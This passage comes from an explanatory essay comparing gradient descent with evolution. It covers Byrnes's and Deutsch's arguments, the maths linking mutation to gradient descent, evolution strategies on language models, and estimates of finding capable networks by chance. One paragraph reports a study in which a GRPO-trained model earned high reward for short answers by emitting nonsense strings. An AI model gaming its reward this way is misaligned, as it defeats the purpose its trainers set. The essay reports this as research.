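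Several readers replied that a model can write notes to itself. A network with 96 layers performs at most 96 layer-steps in sequence for each token, so writing 10,000 tokens and reading them back allows a chain of up to 960,000 steps. However, the last layer's results can reach the first layer only through the token the model chose, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 16 bits.

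Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer. A student who spends months on linear algebra can understand her own notes because her brain has changed, but the model reads its notes with the same weights. The reader who challenged him most thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. He also thought that much AI research could proceed without learning new concepts so deeply.

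Performance on ordinary tasks is unlikely to settle this. One reader worried that the same reasoning, ten years earlier, would have ruled out models doing tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, success on them is not evidence of the kind of learning he means. But then only failure on other tasks could support his view, and the linear algebra experiment would be a fairer test than either kind of result.

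### Deutsch's argument about tests

Byrnes mostly asks what a search could find with reasonable resources, while the physicist David Deutsch asked what test the search would use. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay, he considered whether programmers could evolve an AGI by selecting programs with the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he objected that nobody could automate the test "without first knowing how to write an AGI program".

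Evolving a program takes so many trials that the judging has to be automatic. But the judge has to recognise thinking, and Deutsch holds that only something that can think can do that. The programmers would therefore need an AGI as the judge before they could start evolving one.

Using human judges would avoid this circle, but Deutsch later found a different fault with that approach. In an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021), he imagines a huge online project in which a program improves by talking to people. The project would work only if a program that kept judges unsure for longer was closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that. Dawkins's weasel program succeeded because a string with more correct letters was closer to the target. If a program that fools a judge for ten minutes is no closer to thinking than one that fools a judge for five, selection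 could raise the score indefinitely without producing a program that thinks.

Evolution produced human beings without any thinking judge, so an AGI judge can't be necessary in principle. Deutsch's argument is stronger as a practical point, because developers can't run a few billion years of survival in a natural environment. The opening of his essay, which the Oxford Martin School reproduced, said that the field had made "no progress whatever" in its six decades.

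Developers have since found ways to get much of the missing judgement without programming a judge that can think, and the largest source is human text. In pretraining, the loss for each token is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the loss from about 4.6 to about 2.3. A person has already decided what made sense at that point in the text, and the formula gives the model partial credit for assigning that choice a higher probability. A large model can receive such partial credit trillions of times during pretraining.

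Automatic checkers supply another kind of judgement. Lean, a proof assistant, can verify a mathematical proof written in its formal language without being intelligent. In the discussion of Byrnes's 2026 essay, a reader suggested that models might be able to improve themselves in a closed loop, citing a newly published system that paired a language model with Lean. Byrnes replied that people had done mathematics long before proof assistants existed, so the system differed from human mathematics in an important way. He left open whether such loops would work.

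These replies refute the claim that a search for general intelligence can't begin without an AGI to judge it, but a narrower version of Deutsch's worry remains. Training on text rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, and training with Lean rewards it for a valid proof, but neither measures whether a new concept is worth having. Deutsch (2019) made the related argument that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can choose among existing guesses or adjust them but can't come up with new ones.

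More recently, The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reported his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. Deutsch nevertheless accepted a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked the problem and how it solved it. That is consistent with his earlier argument, because people would be judging a finished achievement, and no training run could use it as a score.

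The replies to Deutsch also support the teaching view more than the selection view. Pretraining works as well as it does because people had already written down a vast number of their judgements.

### Three ways to map training onto biology

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman accepts that training and human learning are very different, and he draws the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. He lists four differences. Networks have separate phases for training and use, while people seem not to. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a comparably fluent person ever encounters. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but training a network in a new skill takes a large dataset. Training a network on one skill can also ruin its performance on another (catastrophic forgetting), whereas human skills fade slowly.

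Buckman argues that the differences disappear once we compare gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Like gradient descent, evolution is slow, needs an immense amount of experience and can lose old abilities. One reader gave the example of land animals losing the ability to breathe underwater. Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, evolution itself follows a gradient. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) also treats the training of language models as very fast evolution, and it explains the models' grasp of language as convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits.

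Buckman raises an objection to his own mapping. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA has information, and at the start of a session they can do far more than a newborn baby. Byrnes makes a related point about the neocortex, which has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). The genome can't specify that many one by one, so he concludes that people acquire almost all their knowledge during their lives. He later cautioned that estimating information from a synapse count is very uncertain, but the gap is wide. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from training, so on this measure training looks more like a lifetime than like evolution.

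A third mapping makes that comparison directly, without any claim about who should design the learning algorithm. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) points out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure, its starting state and the rules by which its connections change. Gradient descent is a rule for changing connections, so its natural counterpart is a rule inside the brain, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on when the neurons on either side of it fire.

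Byrnes broadly agreed. He added that the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view than to his. So part of the dispute about AI is an older dispute about how much of the human mind is innate. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope uses the same contrast between evolution and lifetime learning to reject forecasts of sudden gains in AI ability.

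| Mapping | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a person's learning | What it predicts that the others do not | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers writing the code | Training that continues during use | People will design a fairly simple algorithm that learns as a brain does, and frozen models will not build new fields of knowledge | No such algorithm yet. Nobody had run the linear algebra test as of March 2026 |
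| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning within a prompt | A frozen model can learn quickly from a few examples without losing old skills | Yes for many small tasks, but not for anything like years of study |
| Training as lifetime learning | Choosing the network's layout, starting weights and learning rule | Gradient descent | Training will resemble a person's learning in speed and durability | Mostly not. Training needs far more data and can erase old skills |

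The last mapping is right about where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is the worst at explaining speed and forgetting. Byrnes can explain those failures by saying that current models have the wrong source code, which means that today's models can't provide much evidence against his mapping. Buckman's mapping best explains the speed of in-context learning, and it has the most trouble explaining how much a model knows before it receives a prompt.

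Progress on continual learning, a system's ability to keep acquiring knowledge while in use, could help decide between Byrnes's view and Buckman's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. A solution that relied on longer prompts and better notes, with frozen weights, would support Buckman's comparison, while one that had to keep changing the weights, using an update rule that engineers wrote, would fit Byrnes's account. Readers of Byrnes's 2026 essay pointed to an early hybrid from Sakana, in which one network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for another, but Byrnes did not think it qualified.

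## How gradient descent differs from mutation and selection

Gradient descent calculates each step before taking it, while mutation and selection make random changes and evaluate them afterwards. People can also train a neural network by mutating its weights, and if the mutations are small enough, the weights drift in the direction that gradient descent would have moved them. In that setting, the two methods differ in how much computation they need rather than in kind. This difference grows with the number of weights, and for a model with a billion weights it can determine whether training works at all. The methods still differ in kind when mutations are large, when the system has parts for which no gradient can be calculated, or when rivals in a population affect one another's chances.

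### Small mutations drift downhill

The clearest proof of the connection comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They study a search that holds a single network and repeats three steps:

1. Add an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Work out the resulting change in the loss, ΔU.
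3. If the loss did not rise, keep the mutation. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old weights.

Step 3 is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles. The inverse temperature β sets how strict the search is. At β = 0 the search keeps every mutation, and at infinite β it rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

To see where the weights go on average, write ε_i for the mutation of weight i and g_i for the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. When mutations are small, ΔU is close to the sum of ε_j × g_j over all the weights, and e^(−βΔU) is close to 1 − βΔU. If the search accepted everything, the average move would be zero, because each ε_i is positive as often as negative. Any drift must therefore come from the uphill mutations that the search rejects:

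average move of weight i = −β × average of (ε_i × ΔU), with downhill mutations counted as zero

Every uphill mutation has an equally likely downhill twin with all its signs reversed, and ε_i × ΔU is the same for both. The uphill mutations therefore contribute half of the full average. That full average is σ²g_i, because the mutations of different weights are independent and only the term containing ε_i twice survives. So

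average move of weight i = −(βσ²/2) × g_i

This is a step of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2.

The two-weight model in the first section started with slopes of −20 and −10. If σ is 0.01 and β is 1, the equivalent learning rate is 0.00005, and the weights move by 0.001 and 0.0005 per round on average. The weight with twice the effect on the loss moves twice as far, even though the search calculates no slopes. But each mutation typically changes a weight by about 0.01, so the change in a single round is mostly noise. The search would need about 1,000 rounds to match one gradient descent step at the earlier learning rate of 0.05, which moved the weights by 1 and 0.5. By then the noise in each weight would have built up to about 0.3.

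Making the search stricter removes this noise. Making the mutations smaller is not enough on its own, because the search then needs more of them to cover the same distance. At infinite β, Whitelam and colleagues find that the average move is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight down the slope, regardless of how steep it is. They identify this with clipped gradient descent, a variant that limits the length of each step. In this case, smaller mutations do reduce the noise over a given distance.

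The researchers checked the mathematics by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 parameters and infinite β, single runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. The match also held for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. With β at 1,000, single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path, and only the average of many runs followed it. With larger mutations, a network could still learn, but it no longer followed the gradient-descent path. With even larger mutations, it couldn't learn in any practical amount of time.

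### From a mutating network to natural selection

The search in this proof is a very simplified version of evolution, with one parent and one mutant at a time. Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs no population, and they say that more elaborate schemes, in which networks exchange information or change their layout, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) likewise describes a class of evolutionary algorithms that is formally equivalent, only in certain settings, to stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches of data.

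A similar argument works for an idealised form of natural selection. Suppose a parent splits into two offspring, each with a small mutation, and the fitter one is more likely to found the next generation. On average, the genome then moves up the slope of fitness. The argument needs several conditions that living things don't meet:

| Condition | In nature |
|---|---|
| One fixed measure of fitness | Fitness depends on rivals, predators and a changing environment |
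| A genome made of a fixed number of continuous quantities | DNA has discrete letters, and genomes gain and lose whole stretches |
| Mutations equally likely in every direction | Some mutations arise much more often than others |
| Vanishingly small mutations | Mutations are small compared with the genome, but not vanishingly so |
| One parent and two offspring at a time | Many variants compete at once |
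| No exchange of genes | Sex and gene transfer between organisms mix lineages |

The last two conditions can be relaxed. The argument still works in a large population if mutations are so rare that each one spreads to every member or dies out before the next appears. It also works with many mutations at once, as long as genes eventually mix through the whole population. This mixing requirement excludes the formation of new species, which is one of the most distinctive things evolution does.

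Even when all the conditions hold, calling the two processes "equivalent" overstates their similarity. The length of an evolutionary step can depend on the steepness of the slope in ways that the length of an ordinary gradient descent step doesn't. Unless mutations are very small, their effects also depend on the curvature of the landscape, whereas a gradient step depends only on the local slope. The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples, so it isn't spread evenly over all directions as random mutations are.

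Pretraining usually has one fixed loss, so it resembles the idealised model of selection, which assumes fixed fitness, more closely than biological evolution does. The main exceptions are methods such as self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself and its opponents improve as it does.

### What a direction costs

Most people who train networks by mutation today use evolution strategies, a family of methods that try many random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that scored well. Suppose the network has d weights with current values μ, and f is a score to maximise. The method draws N random directions, v_1 to v_N, each a list of d independent numbers from a standard bell curve. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, use an update that, for N trials, has the form

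ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) × the sum over all N trials of f(μ + σv_i) × v_i

Each trial's direction contributes to ĝ in proportion to its score, and the weights then move a small step along ĝ. The update uses only the scores, so it doesn't require knowing how f works internally.

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient g measures how good the estimate is. A cosine of 1 means the directions agree exactly, and 0 means they are at right angles. For small σ, and after subtracting the average score as implementations commonly do, trial i counts in proportion to the slope along its own direction. The estimate is then close to the average of (g · v_i) × v_i. Now choose axes so that the first points along g, which has length |g|:

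- Along g, the estimate averages N squared random numbers, multiplied by |g|. The mean of each square is 1, so the result is about |g|.
- Along each of the other d − 1 axes, it averages N products of two unrelated random numbers, again multiplied by |g|. The mean is zero, but the typical error is |g|/√N.

Each sideways error is small, but there are d − 1 of them. Adding the squares gives a total squared length of about |g|²(1 + d/N), and so

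cosine ≈ √(N/(N + d))

A search could instead copy the single best mutant and discard the rest. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, draw this contrast between evolution strategies, which combine every score into one step, and random guessing around pretrained weights, which keeps the top scorers as models. For a network with a billion weights, the two uses of the same trials give very different directions:

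| Trials per update | Cosine when all scores are combined | Cosine of the single best mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 0.00019 |

With 30 trials, the combined estimate is within about a hundredth of a degree of a right angle to the gradient. Increasing the number of trials to a million improves the estimate by a factor of nearly 200, while the best single mutation improves by a factor of about 2.4.

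In general, determining the gradient from trials alone takes about d trials, however the results are combined, because the gradient consists of d unknown slopes and each trial gives one number. Nudging each weight in turn, as in the two-weight example, is practical for two weights but not for a billion. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of three ordinary runs of the network, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass.

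The mutations also have to get smaller as networks grow. A random mutation to d weights has a length of about σ√d, so even with σ at 0.001, it moves a billion-weight model a distance of about 32. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average update converges to the true gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. They also show that if σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth functions.

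### Bits per generation

Selection has a similar limit when measured in bits. Suppose the worse half of a population dies each round and the survivors double to restore its size. The share of the population that carries any variant can then at most double per round. A variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 needs at least 10 rounds to reach everybody, and picking one out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. Selection therefore supplies at most one bit per round, and less when luck affects who survives. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that natural selection adds only a handful of bits to a genome each generation is based on this kind of accounting. That limit also restricts how much genes can specify about an animal's goals.

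Sexual recombination can speed up adaptation. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay modeled a genome of G sites, each either right or wrong, with fitness equal to the number of right ones. The population gains about one right site per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but it can gain on the order of √G with recombination.

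Suppose half the sites in a genome of G sites are right and mating has shuffled them thoroughly. The number of right sites varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2. If only the better half survive, the survivors average about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G sites, above the mean. When they mate, shuffling restores the variation without losing the gain. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is about 4,000 more right sites in one generation.

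Even with recombination, the cull can at most double any variant's share. Recombination helps by improving the candidates, because an offspring can inherit good sites from parents that acquired them separately. MacKay's model assumes that each site contributes to fitness independently, and the advantage would be smaller if shuffling broke up good combinations. Evolution strategies get much of their efficiency in a similar way. They combine the whole population's mutations in proportion to their scores, which is more like mating among all the members than descent from one winner.

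For a network with a billion parameters, backpropagation computes a billion slopes, while testing a mutated candidate gives only one score. All the slopes come from the same batch of examples and much of what they contain is noise, so they provide fewer than a billion bits of new information. Still, having a slope for every parameter means that the training data, rather than the number of candidates tested, usually limits how fast the network can learn.

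### Moving the test into the generator

Bennett and Dietterich use the term "test incorporation" for moving knowledge from the test into the generator. Backpropagation does this to generate-and-test, although they don't discuss neural networks. If the process is taken to its limit, as in solving an equation with algebra, there is no test left to run.

Test incorporation requires access to the inside of both the generator and the test. The safe-cracker can't see into the lock, so the only possible improvement is to avoid repeating combinations. Bennett and Dietterich also describe the opposite case, a rigid program that displays messages from a bulletin board one at a time. The reader knows which messages are relevant but can't tell the program, so must step through them all. Biological evolution is like the bulletin board program, because no information about which mutations would help an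 animal reaches the chemistry that copies its DNA.

In deep learning, the loss and the network that feeds into it are both known formulas. Backpropagation uses them to compute how to change each weight to reduce the loss. An evolution strategy can use the same loss, but it sees only the resulting score. The score reflects partial improvements, but the search needs many scores to estimate the gradient that could be computed directly from the formulas.

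Gradient descent incorporates the test only partially. A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights, so it has to be recalculated at every step. This is also why too high a learning rate overshot the answer in the two-weight example. Bennett and Dietterich call something similar run-time incorporation, where information enters the generator only as the search uncovers it. They also found that test incorporation couldn't account for every search method. Simple hill climbing, which takes any step that improves the score, finds the best solution only if the landscape has a single hill and no flat ledges. Whether it does depends on how the generator's steps and the test's scores fit together, so nobody can find out by examining either one alone. Gradient descent similarly depends on small changes in the weights having smooth effects on the loss, and engineers choose network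 components partly to make that true.

Some methods fall between the two extremes. Cendra and colleagues searched for better versions of pretrained language models using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. They restricted the search to 64 random directions and the size of the step. In most of their comparisons, 200 candidates chosen this way produced a single model that matched or beat the best of 1,000 random mutations. On one set of harder maths problems, though, the chosen models did slightly worse than the models they started from. The method calculates no gradient, but its variation is not blind, because each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones.

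Test incorporation trades generality for power. Naive generate-and-test needs only a different test to work on a new problem. Backpropagation works only if every part of the calculation has a usable slope, and many things developers care about, such as whether a program runs or a final answer is correct, have no usable slope. In those cases, a method that needs only scores has an advantage.

### Evolution strategies on large models

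In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) mutated all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of 30. For years, researchers had used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million weights, usually with much larger populations, and models a thousand times bigger had seemed too large for the method.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The model earned its reward from the finished answer. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, and allowed each method the same number of evaluations on training puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by four of the seven models:

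| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | Best GRPO result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run but used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run, so the tuning favoured reinforcement learning.

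Both methods in this comparison, reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, had to estimate the gradient of the reward. Reinforcement learning samples answers word by word and uses backpropagation to make the rewarded ones more likely. When a long answer gets a single reward, it is hard to tell which words earned it. Evolution strategies avoid that problem by making one random change to the weights and letting the mutated model write the whole answer without further randomness. Because both methods relied on estimates, the result doesn't show that mutation can rival backpropagation when backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss directly, as it does in pretraining.

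In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for giving short answers. When they trained it using GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols that earned a high reward. This never happened with evolution strategies, even though they had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because an evolution strategy maximises the average score of mutated models around the current one, and a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights doesn't raise that average much. If the mutations were vanishingly small, the mutated models would be almost identical to the current one and the difference would disappear. The explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it directly, and the experiment covered one model with four runs per setting.

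Sarkar and colleagues attempted pretraining, where the network starts from random weights. They first had to reduce the computation that large populations require. Mutating a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs normally takes a million random numbers for each member of the population. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one random number for each input and one for each output, 2,000 in total, and changes each weight by the product of its input's number and its output's number. A single mutation of this kind is very restricted, but the weighted sum of many mutations isn't. For billion-parameter models with large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

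They used it to pretrain a small six-layer language model on text read one character at a time. The model's weights were all 8-bit integers, and it relied on the clipping that happens when an integer gets too big instead of the smooth functions usually placed between layers. Ordinary backpropagation isn't suited to such a network. The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, and larger populations did better. The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of new text. A network trained by backpropagation did worse, at 3.58.

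Evolution's better score did not come from a like-for-like comparison. The backpropagation baseline was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, using ordinary decimal arithmetic, while EGGROLL trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time. The two networks had the same number of layers and the same width, but the difference in scores could come from the design as well as the training method. The baseline also used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train Transformers with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. Both scores are poor by the standards of large language models, which score below 1 bit per byte on ordinary text. The experiment does show that, given enough computing time for the trials, evolution strategies can pretrain a language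 model, including one that backpropagation can't easily train.

A fine-tuning method that doesn't use backpropagation needs less memory, so it can test more candidates at once. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, which doesn't use backpropagation, with GRPO, which does. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL ran 1,024 attempts in parallel on one GPU, while GRPO could fit only 64.

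### Why 30 mutations can be enough

For a model with 7 billion weights and a population of 30, the cosine formula gives about 0.00007, so nearly all of each update in the Countdown experiments should have been sideways movement. The models still improved, most likely because the loss is almost flat in those directions and moving sideways therefore does little harm.

Suppose an update moves the weights by η times the estimated gradient. The slope lowers the loss by about η|g|². The curvature of the loss raises it again, by about

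(η²/2) × |g|² × λ × (1 + r/N)

where λ is the sharpest curvature in any direction, which the true gradient is assumed to follow, and r is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by λ. If the loss curves equally in every direction, r equals the number of weights. If it curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, r is small, however many weights there are. This makes r a measure of the effective dimension of the problem. With the best choice of η for each method, one update from an evolution strategy makes

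N/(N + r)

times as much progress as one step of exact gradient descent. With 30 trials and an effective dimension of a billion, that is 0.00000003. With an effective dimension of 100, it is 23%. The cosine is the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. Cendra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pretrained model learned to solve 91% of a set of school maths problems when researchers trained only 13 parameters. They also report its finding that training on rewards needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters than training on example answers. Thirteen parameters can't contain much mathematics, so the skill must already have been present in the pretrained weights, and the training mostly had to bring it out. A network with random weights has to learn spelling, grammar and facts from scratch, which presumably means changing in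 a great many directions that matter. This fits Sarkar and colleagues' pretraining results, in which a population of 2 did much worse than larger ones trained on the same data.

Qiu and colleagues offer low dimension only as a possible explanation for why a small population was enough. They also suggest that random mutations smooth out a jagged reward, which would help regardless of dimension. Training 13 parameters shows that a few directions are enough to improve a model, but the argument about small populations also requires the other directions to be flat, which this result doesn't show. Measuring one model's effective dimension at random initialization and again after pretraining would test the explanation directly.

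## Whether a capable network could be found by chance

Random mutations can improve a pretrained language model, probably because pretraining has already produced most of the model's capabilities. Whether chance could produce those capabilities without pretraining is still an open question. The chance-assembly argument depends on the answer, because its sixth premise is that before the test, nothing made a working mechanism more likely than a useless one.

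Luck could help someone find a capable network in several ways. They could draw all the weights at random and happen to get a capable network. They could happen to start gradient descent from unusually good random weights. Or they could make random changes to a trained network and keep the ones that raise its score.

### Drawing all the weights at random

Before training, developers fill a network with random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability that such a draw would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. They counted two networks as equivalent if the KL divergence between their output probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

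This probability is too small to estimate by drawing networks and counting successes, so Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and measure the surrounding region in which behaviour stays almost the same. They pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. For a network with n weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. They also account for how often the starting bell curve produces weights in each part of the region.

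The exponent makes this average very hard to measure. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. Nearly all the volume therefore lies along rare, long directions that a random sample misses, so the simple estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by favouring directions in which behaviour changes slowly, which they found using information that Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores. The result is still a lower bound, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m.

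Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million. For Pythia, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. By comparison, Dawkins's monkey had about 1 chance in 10^40 of typing its line. They liken the Pythia figure to correctly guessing an atom chosen from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

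The bound may be loose. It amounts to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 or fewer that computers normally use to store one. Either the method still misses much of the region, or training moved many weights to values that the starting bell curve rarely produces.

The estimate also leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space. For example, reordering the units within a layer rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, but even a hundred such layers would change the exponent by only about 257,000 out of 360 million. More seriously, the estimate leaves out every network that predicts text as well as Pythia but makes different predictions. The chance of drawing any language model as good as Pythia could therefore be much higher than the estimate.

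### The volume hypothesis

A network found by drawing random weights until they fitted the training data would have passed its test by luck, like Weng's guessing program. Early experiments on small networks suggested that such a network need not do as badly on new data as Weng's program did. As Scherlis and Belrose recount, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried an algorithm called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

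Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, but those that also work on new data take up more of weight space than those that don't, so a setting drawn at random from all those that fit will probably generalise. Mingard and colleagues (2021) had already found evidence that gradient descent reaches each solution about as often as random drawing would. Teney and colleagues (2024) later found that networks with random weights compute very simple functions. A simple function that fits the training data often works on new data too.

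If the hypothesis is right, a network found by luck could still be reliable, but it would be no easier to find. As with Weng's program, the number of tries needed could grow exponentially with the number of examples. A bias towards simple functions shortens the search when the right rule is simple, but a language model also has to learn a vast number of facts that don't follow from any simple rule.

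In its strongest form, the hypothesis says that training amounts to random drawing with a filter. The probability density of finishing at weights θ is then proportional to

ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the starting distribution and L is the loss. The route that training takes would make no difference. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. On a bowl-shaped loss surface, gradient descent moves down the steep directions much faster than the gentle ones, so the weights bunch up in the steep directions in a way that the formula doesn't predict.

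They favour weaker versions, in which training is still more likely to end in a larger region. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data,

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(volume of A / volume of B) + ln(density of A / density of B)

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, and density is that probability divided by the region's volume. The strongest version makes the density term zero when the two regions have the same training loss. In the weaker version, the volume term only has to be the larger of the two.

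To test the idea, Scherlis and Belrose trained a normal image classifier and a "poisoned" one, which they also trained to do badly on a set of held-out images. Both fitted their training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and the region around it was smaller, as the hypothesis predicts. Its region had been the larger one for much of training, until the poisoned network began to overfit at around 30,000 steps. This is modest support, since it comes from one pair of networks and compares lower bounds rather than true volumes.

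Scherlis and Belrose also note that networks trained with Adam and similar algorithms often generalise worse than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They suggest that these algorithms partly cancel the advantage of the larger regions. That would fit the weaker hypothesis, but it also means that volume alone can't explain which solution a network reaches, because the training algorithm affects it too.

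Even a rough version of the hypothesis creates a problem for premise 6. Engineers choose the network's design, and if the design makes simple, general mechanisms common, useful and useless mechanisms were not equally likely before the test.

### A lucky starting point

The lottery-ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019, is that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", whose starting weights happen to suit training. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the connections whose weights had ended up smallest, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. When they trained this smaller network, it often did as well as the full one. It learned less well when they gave it new random weights instead.

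Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, summarise the hypothesis as the claim that random initialisation will only rarely produce weights that train well. This is more of a problem for a small network than for a large one, because a large network contains many more possible subnetworks, or "tickets". There are more than 10^215 ways to keep 200 connections out of 1,000, and a large network has far more than 1,000 connections. It may therefore not need much luck to contain at least one ticket that trains well.

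A winning ticket also needs training by gradient descent before it becomes a capable network, though its starting weights are well suited to that training. Frankle and Carbin's method could identify the ticket only after training the whole network.

Nielson and Elton cited a stronger finding, that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights. The weights are set by chance, but someone still has to search for such a subnetwork by using the training data to decide which connections to keep. For a network with a million connections, that means a million yes-or-no decisions.

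### Random changes to a trained network

Gan and Isola found a setting in which blind guessing does work. They took pretrained language models, added a small random number to every weight, and tested the altered copies. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change raises the score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, s for the score, and ε for the random change, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. The density determines whether guessing is practical. If it is 1 in 1,000, 5,000 guesses have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. If it is 1 in a billion, the same number of guesses has a chance of about 1 in 200,000.

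The density rose with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies of each model on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the smallest model, 8% of the copies did at least as well as the original on Countdown and 0% did on GSM8K. For the largest, 60% did on Countdown and 64% did on GSM8K.

A change too small to matter would raise the score about as often as it lowered it, so a share of around half may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better. But the share of copies that beat the original by a margin of 5% also rose with size, which better noise tolerance doesn't explain as easily.

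The altered copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1, so the result is 0 if the same copies do best at everything and close to 1 if success on one task is unrelated to success on another. This measure also rose with model size. These results suggest that the original models were compromises between many tasks, and that a random change could improve performance on one task at the expense of others.

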